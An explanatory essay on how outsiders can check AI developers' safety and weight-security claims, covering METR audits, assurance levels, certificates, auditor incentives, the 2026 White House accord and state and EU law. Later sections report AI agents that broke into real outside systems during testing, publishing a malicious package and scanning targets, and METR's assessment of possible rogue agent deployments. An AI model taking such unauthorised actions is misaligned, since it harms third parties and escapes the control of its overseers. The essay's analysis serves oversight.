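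Asking the questions in this order saves time. A customer worried about theft, for example, can stop at the first one if the auditor never looked at how the company stores its weights.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a good report to practise on because METR is unusually open about its terms. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, and told METR how it monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the finding would soon be out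 of date.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. Each could also leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of that information. The silent exit is the more serious weakness, because if a company had left after disliking its private results, the published report could have been accurate but missing the worst case. Naming the participants at the start would largely fix this, because readers would notice who had dropped out.

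### What editing rights do to a report

METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on two different sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers of any review subject to a veto have to allow for harsher ones that were never published.

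The terms were better for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions freely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable, but the removals leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. Outsiders can at least tell that they are doing so, because METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

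METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the company's right to redact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

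The public wording was defensible, but only someone with the private version could have known how close it came to being indefensible. A security audit on similar terms could hide the same kind of gap. For example, a company could publicly report "no critical weaknesses" after rating eleven weaknesses just below critical.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and they want every audit report to state its level. The table lists the levels and how ready they judged each one to be in January 2026.

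| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with safety filters on or off. A few internal documents and written statements by the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some attempts to break the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots done |
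| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside the main systems. Samples of training logs, records of chip use, internal safety arguments, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, much longer attacks, checking that customers get the model that the auditor tested, comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs. Authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
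| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure, inspections at short notice, several separately chosen audit teams | Hardware attestation, taking sample chips apart, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the upper two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the price at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above that. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so price is unlikely to stop a large developer.

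The most important distinction in the scheme is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues say that the lower two levels can catch unintentional errors but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor gathers much more direct evidence, but still assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that the company isn't deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 auditor might well find a copy of the weights that an engineer forgot to list, but would probably miss one that an executive had told staff to hide.

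A clean AAL-2 report should therefore raise a reader's confidence by different amounts, depending on what the reader suspects. Suppose an honest, careful developer passes 95 percent of the time, a careless one 20 percent and a deceitful one 80 percent. A customer who starts out 60 percent confident that the developer is honest and careful ends up about 88 percent confident if their only worry is carelessness, but only about 64 percent if it is deceit. The figures are illustrative, but most reasonable changes to them would still leave a gap between the two results.

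The upper two levels, which were not yet feasible in January 2026, are also meant to catch deception. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a reader who thought the company would cheat at every opportunity.

### What has been tried since January 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In March 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and again worked from the unredacted text (METR 2026). The four-company exercise went further in some ways because it examined how companies used and monitored AI internally instead of testing one product. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessments, from August to October 2026.

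METR's assessments have some features of AAL-2, such as wide access to non-public information, but they fall far short of AAL-3, which requires years of continuous monitoring and authority to look at anything. They have lasted weeks or months, and METR's investigators at OpenAI had to ask for each record they wanted. They have also mostly examined how AI systems behave, and checking whether a foreign government could steal the weights takes different auditors. The early-2027 estimate for AAL-3 now looks optimistic.

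### Right about the system, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a reader could draw the wrong conclusion about an AI developer from an accurate, clean audit report on its best-known chatbot.

The chatbot may have the strongest controls of any of the developer's systems. The company probably also runs unreleased research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for single customers, and it may have installed weights in a customer's own data centre. An audit of the chatbot alone could miss weaker controls on these other systems, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". The remedy is for the auditor to get the full list of systems and choose which ones to examine.

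"Configuration drift" means that the deployed system differs from the one audited, either because it changed after the audit or because it never matched. The weights can stay the same while the developer loosens a filter, lets the model browse the web or sends some customers' questions to a different model. A hash of the weights won't reveal any of this, so the report has to record the settings as well, and the developer has to tell the auditor when they change.

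Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, yet carry out each step if a user spreads the steps over several innocent-looking conversations. In ordinary security, separate teams may guard the stored weights and the staff accounts well, while a forgotten maintenance program holds a password to both. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside strong controls.

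The fourth error probably matters most when judging a promise about weights. A developer may protect its public service well, with secure logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave its training machines or weight storage comparatively exposed. A thief who takes the weights from storage bypasses the service's protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and expect there are similar cases nobody has made public.

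For this reason, they want auditors to assess the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. That is expensive, and a narrower audit can still be worth having if its conclusion is limited to what the auditors examined.

### What the common certificates cover

Many developers already hold reports or certificates from conventional security assessors. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls (its safeguards and procedures) against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Accredited certifiers check companies against the international standards ISO 27001 and ISO 42001.

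| Document | What the assessor checks | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date | That staff follow them |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls also worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | That they would stop a government's hackers |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks | That the risks it decided to accept are small |
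| ISO 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing its development or use of AI | That any particular model is safe, or its weights secure |
| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers can reach an agreed target in an agreed time | That attackers with more skill or patience would fail |

A SOC 2 Type II report is stronger evidence than a Type I because it tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, while a Type I only assesses their design on a single date. Some of these controls help protect model weights, such as promptly closing the accounts of people who leave the company. But the company writes the description of the audited system, and it can leave out its cloud provider's controls. ISO certificates also have a stated scope, which customers can check to see whether it includes the training machines and weight storage or only the service they log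 in to.

The SOC 2 report itself is also worth requesting, because the auditor lists the failed tests there and a website badge leaves them out. A company can hold a valid report that lists a dozen failures. Companies usually share the report under a confidentiality agreement.

Brundage and colleagues consider conventional security assessment mature, but they find outside assessment of AI-specific risks, including the protection of model weights, far less developed. A developer can therefore have sound ordinary security, and documents to prove it, while its most valuable files, the weights, receive little outside scrutiny.

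Penetration testers try to break in, so their results come closer to showing a customer whether an attacker could. They look for unexpected weaknesses and chain small ones together, which a checklist can't do. Their reports usually rank the flaws and recommend repairs, and a second round can show whether the repairs worked. The results depend heavily on the rules of engagement. If the company gave the testers ten days and put the weight storage off limits, their failure to steal the weights is no evidence that the weights are secure. A useful summary states the target, the time allowed, what was off limits, whether the testers started with an employee's account, and which flaws remain open.

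### A seal without the checks

Sometimes a certifier skips checks it has promised. The American company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard, had already used a security company's ratings in 2006 to compare websites with and without the seal. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from buying one. The seal's likelihood ratio was therefore below 1, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it.

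An AI developer's customer can't easily repeat Edelman's study, because there are too few leading developers to compare. But the customer can find out whether an accreditation body supervises the certifier, and whether the certifier has ever refused or withdrawn a certificate.

### How much a sample can find

Auditors rarely check everything. They might take 59 of a company's access requests and confirm that a manager approved each one. If the auditor picks them at random from a large number, the chance of finding at least one fault is:

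chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of requests lack an approval and an auditor checks a random sample of 59, each sampled request has a 95 percent chance of having one. The chance that all 59 have approvals is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent, so the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding the problem.

| Share of items with the fault | Chance that 59 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
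|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A clean sample of 59 is therefore good evidence that the company doesn't routinely skip approvals, but almost no evidence that nobody ever has. Sampling works much better for financial audits, where a few small errors rarely matter, than for model weights, which a thief needs to copy only once. If a log holds 10,000 exports and one of them was a theft, a random sample of 59 has a 0.6 percent chance of including it. The auditor would have to check 9,500 to have a 95 percent chance.

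To find rare, serious events, auditors should check every record rather than a sample where possible. For example, a program could compare all 10,000 exports with the list of approved ones.

The formula also works only if the auditor recognises a fault on seeing it. If 5 percent of the approvals are forgeries and the auditor spots one in ten of those it examines, the chance of finding any drops from 95 percent to about 26 percent. The formula doesn't apply if the company picks the 59 requests itself.

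### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, which can bias the audit. Brundage and colleagues recount that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had good reason to keep Enron happy, and it sometimes audited arrangements it had helped design.

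Fixing the auditor's fee in advance, whatever the findings, helps a little, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a limit would be hard to meet in AI, where a specialist auditor may have only a few possible clients.

Besides money, the need to stay on good terms with companies can put pressure on auditors. METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected its four-company report. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Most editors would cut such claims too, but an auditor with a legal right to enter would have less reason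 to worry about the company's reaction.

Brundage and colleagues discuss several other ways to pay:

- Insurers could hire the auditors. An insurer loses money if an auditor is too lenient, although it may care little about harms that its policy doesn't cover, such as a rival state getting the weights.
- A regulator could run a fund and assign the auditors.
- The industry could pay a levy to an independent body.
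- Large customers in regulated sectors could share the cost.

They recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence about which works best. One of the few good experiments took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories use randomly assigned auditors instead, who were paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging AI security. Still, the experiment is much better evidence about whether clients influence auditors than anyone's assurance that they don't.

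AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, takes no cash from leading AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. MINT Research quotes Brundage's suggestion that "auditees can pay but not select". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding, so that companies no longer pick their own assessors.

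Somebody also has to check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of such checks a loophole in the White House agreement. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if accreditation became compulsory, but the point is sound. In the United States, an oversight board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can punish poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Until one exists, a customer has to judge the auditor largely by its reputation and published terms.

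### Internal audit

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks other departments' work and is somewhat independent of the people building the product. This team can find things an outside auditor would miss, because it is there all year, it knows where embarrassing records are kept, and the company has less reason to keep secrets from it. But Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

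Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, explains why. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees certify much of the company's work on its behalf, and by then Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees reported "undue pressure" from managers, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers overruled some of the experts who did raise them.

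Internal audit is most useful to an outsider when an external auditor can build on it by reading the past year's internal reports, seeing which problems management fixed, and repeating some of the checks. A customer can also ask whether the internal audit team reports to the board or, like Nvidia's new compliance officer, partly to the chief executive.

### Auditors as a route for leaks

Developers object that every auditor with deep access is one more person who could leak secrets or lose a laptop. An auditor that works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Government hackers might well find a small non-profit auditor easier to break into than a developer.

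METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes attackers got no sensitive information in either incident. It called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

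Much of the risk comes from what auditors take away, and they often don't need to take anything. For example, an auditor checking weight security needs to see who can open the weight files but doesn't need a copy of them. Auditors can read documents at the company's offices or on computers the company monitors. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", where a few people examine a rival's secrets and are kept away from decisions those secrets could influence. An audit team can also divide the work so that no member sees everything, and contracts can make the auditor liable for leaks.

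Tests of the model itself can go further. In August 2026 Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call this a double-blind evaluation in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, never saw the weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither their questions nor the model's replies. Each side had to approve the code before it ran. The test took place inside a trusted execution environment, as in the Cambridge design for attestable audits, which used an open-weight model.

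MINT Research describes the limits. Google kept some of its code secret, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting that part. Google's own cloud services signed and checked the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust one part of Google not to help another. The model fit on a single chip, which the largest models would not. The protection was expected to slow the computing by less than 5 percent, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. Google and its partners published the method but no safety score.

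The pilot weakens the argument that a developer can't allow outside tests without risking its weights. It doesn't address the parts of an audit that involve interviewing staff or tracing cables, for which developers still depend on vetting, supervision and contracts.

A developer can reasonably insist on such precautions and may have good grounds for withholding a particular document. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors are already allowed to do. The audit report should then list what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

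## Penalties, disclosure duties and the record of past promises

A developer may lose nothing by refusing to show an auditor a document or by making a false statement. This matters to readers because a company that is breaking a promise is less likely to repeat it where false statements are heavily penalized.

In this illustrative example, the customer starts out 60 percent confident that a developer keeps its promise. A press release raised that only to about 61 percent, because 95 percent of honest developers would issue one, but so would 90 percent of promise-breakers. If the same statement appeared in a document that exposed the developer to a large fine for a false claim, and only 40 percent of promise-breakers would risk that, the customer's confidence would rise to about 78 percent. The threat of a fine might also deter some honest developers. If only 80 percent of them made the statement,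 confidence would still reach 75 percent.

| If the company breaks the promise | Example | What limits the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | A published goal, such as those in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | The company never undertook to meet it |
| It loses reputation | A pledge signed at the White House | Somebody has to notice, and customers have to care |
| It is in breach of contract | A clause that keeps the weights at two listed sites | Usually only the customer can enforce it, and many contracts cap the damages |
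| It pays a fine | A false statement about a safety framework that California law requires | The maximum may be small for a large company |
| It faces a lawsuit | California's case against OpenAI | Cases can take years, and the result is uncertain |

A promise can move from one row to another if, for example, a customer asks the developer to put a sentence from its website in the contract. If the developer's lawyers then change "all copies of the weights" to "all production copies", the customer learns that the website's promise may not hold for every copy.

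### What companies could show for their 2023 promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House, including one to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their promises.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which made 480 decisions for the 16 companies. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76 percent, then settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Disagreement on about a quarter of the items is high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute it partly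 to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was about 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed about a year later than most of the others. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17 percent. It had three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, Google and Amazon one each, and the other 11 none, for a total of 8. The published paper also gives the weight security average as 22.9 percent in one place, but only 17 percent fits the other results.

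The three indicators were cybersecurity for the model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider threat programme.

A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept the promise, not that the company broke it. The companies hadn't promised to publish evidence about weight security, and some may have had good security without disclosing it. The commitment also fits some of them badly. Several of the 16 largely don't develop their own models, and Meta, one of the 11, publishes the weights of many of its models, so it had less to protect.

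The need for secrecy explains only part of the result. At least one company met each of the three indicators, so a company can evidently publish something on each point without compromising its security. The other companies could probably have published as much.

The high scores also need careful reading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them only because they made no models that generate either. Companies earned the point for weight security by disclosing how they protect their model weights, and nobody tested whether the protection worked.

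Wang and colleagues conclude that the White House made a design mistake by collecting public promises without setting up any way to monitor them. They recommend precise wording, commitments that fit each company's role, and public verification. For instance, a company could report after six months what it had done about each commitment and what it would have done without the commitment.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

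A scorecard based on a company's own documents can't reveal a failure that the company hasn't noticed. Several developers discovered such failures in the summer of 2026, when they learned that their models had entered real outside systems during tests.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that Anthropic began its review two days after the disclosure, on 23 July. A week later, Anthropic announced three incidents. One Claude model had got into an organisation's live database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets.

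That first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

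The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a fifth case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, whereas the models in Anthropic's own incidents had access because of a configuration mistake.

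Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The confirmations leave little doubt that these incidents happened, but they don't rule out others.

The January incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months. If a customer had asked in June whether Claude had ever broken into a real system during a test, Anthropic could have answered "not that we know of" in good faith. A penalty for lying doesn't prevent such honest mistakes. The company has to search its records to find these incidents, and Anthropic did so only after a competitor's embarrassment and then an outside review gave it a reason to.

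Penalties can discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a motive to limit its search, for example by stopping after 141,000 transcripts. A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing concealment and late reports more heavily than the incidents themselves.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House responded to these incidents with another voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Four chief executives signed for their companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Elon Musk signed for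 xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company training and deploying leading models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
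2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually make sense.

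None of the four layers mentions stolen weights. The promise concerns what models do, so a company could keep it completely and still lose a copy of its best model to a foreign government. The auditor's task is also loosely defined, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish it.

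The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan lists five. The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company should do | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
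| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | If the company or the auditor names the other |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | By reading it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee | Only if the company discloses it, and "aim to" leaves room to miss it |

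The dates make the promise easier to test, because on 1 January anybody can ask six companies who their auditor is, and a company that won't answer will look bad. But the promise sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, receive a report in 2029 and still have met the deadline. The auditors may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist, so they could at first have little to audit against.

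In a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), Semafor calls the accord nonbinding and says the December meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair, since breaking a dated public promise to the White House is more embarrassing than breaking a vague one.

The task force's first action was to tell companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It did so after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of the leaders is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches and hacks. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules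 at its first official meeting, on 15 October, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. The administration has informal power over these companies because they want its contracts and goodwill, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it is using that power.

### Whether a moral obligation is enough

Supporters see the accord as a quick way to get rival companies to accept the same duties. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered. Zuckerberg and Amodei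 each described it as only a start.

Trump himself made a practical argument, telling reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The argument has some merit, since regulators do lack technical staff. But METR made substantial progress examining OpenAI's records in six days, so lack of access is at least part of the difficulty.

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when caution slows them down. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Two weeks before the accord, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation, run with the industry but with legal power to certify evaluators, set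 rules and enforce them. Nguyen also wants companies to disclose how they pay their reviewers, and to fund evaluators through a separate non-profit body.

The critics have the stronger argument about evidence. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it includes an outside auditor and, since December, dates. It still lacks the public reporting that Wang and colleagues recommended, and a company that ignored it would suffer only damage to its reputation. A customer can reasonably take a signature as a sign that the company means to set up the four layers, but it shows very little about whether they will work.

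A voluntary promise may have legal consequences even if the document containing it sets no penalties. US consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it to pursue TRUSTe for skipping yearly checks that TRUSTe had advertised. A developer that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might face a similar case. However, Duball observes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

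### What the binding rules let an outsider check

Three US states and the European Union have rules with penalties attached.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
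| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
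| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, or about following the company's own framework | The attorney general can sue over them | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information |

California's law helps ordinary readers most, because it makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. If a developer promises in its framework that two people must approve every export of weights, but one engineer can export them alone, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. Customers can't sue under that provision, but they know that a lie in the framework is illegal. The developer may redact material for security reasons, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those reasons allow, describe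 what kind of material it removed and why.

The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it wouldn't cover an honest "not that we know of". The company also writes its own framework, and if it can be fined for breaking a precise promise, it has a reason to write a vague one. A reader should therefore check how specific the framework is before relying on the penalty.

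The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign government would probably not qualify, and break-ins like Claude's, in which nobody was hurt, may not either. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public gets only a yearly summary without names.

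New York's law resembles California's but has a shorter reporting deadline. The state has opened registration for the developers the law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois goes further on checking than California and New York, which mostly rely on what a company writes about itself. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the law requires the audits, an Illinois auditor should depend less on the company's goodwill than METR has. How much this helps will depend on the auditor's access and on who chooses the auditor.

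The EU's AI Act is binding law, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out a way to comply with it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That chapter comes closest to the testable claims a customer would want about weights. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. It should encrypt stored weights and keep an internal register of every device and location that holds them, which an auditor would start from. It can use different measures if they achieve the same goals. If somebody steals the weights, it must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of the theft, whether or not anyone is hurt. These duties lapse once a model is less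 capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would then gain little by stealing it.

However, most of this goes to the AI Office rather than the public, so customers benefit only indirectly, if the Office reads the documents carefully and asks hard questions.

A $1 million California fine would hardly affect a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in less than an hour. If the developer saved $10 million by hiding a backup and had a 5 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost of that fine would be $50,000. The EU maximum for the same company would be $300 million. Its expected cost would be $15 million, enough to make hiding the backup unprofitable, but regulators rarely impose the maximum.

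Even a small fine can matter, because a finding that a company lied to a state could cost it far more in lost customers than the fine itself and would help anyone else who wanted to sue. But state laws may not last. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state rules on AI, so a customer who relies on one of these laws should check that it still applies.

### What a court can make a company hand over

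On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Whoever wins, the case could produce better evidence than any voluntary review, because US lawsuits include a stage called discovery. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, send written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses in person. A judge can punish a party that refuses, whereas METR could only ask OpenAI for records. A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant records, so deleting an embarrassing email is itself risky.

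A voluntary review may never include a company's internal emails. The New York Times obtained some of OpenAI's and reported in September that executives had brushed aside staff warnings about security months before the attack. According to Duball's summary of the report, the executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate checks. A court can order disclosure of the whole exchange, including anything that supports the company's side, while a newspaper has only what its sources provide.

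Discovery covers only what is relevant to the claims, so a case about escaped agents may reveal little about how OpenAI guards its weights. Companies can withhold their lawyers' advice and ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential. Most lawsuits settle before trial, and a settlement can leave the documents sealed. Customers may still learn something from the court filings, since exhibits sometimes become public long before a verdict.

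Private parties can also sue. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack under a California computer-crime law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even if its agents acted on their own.

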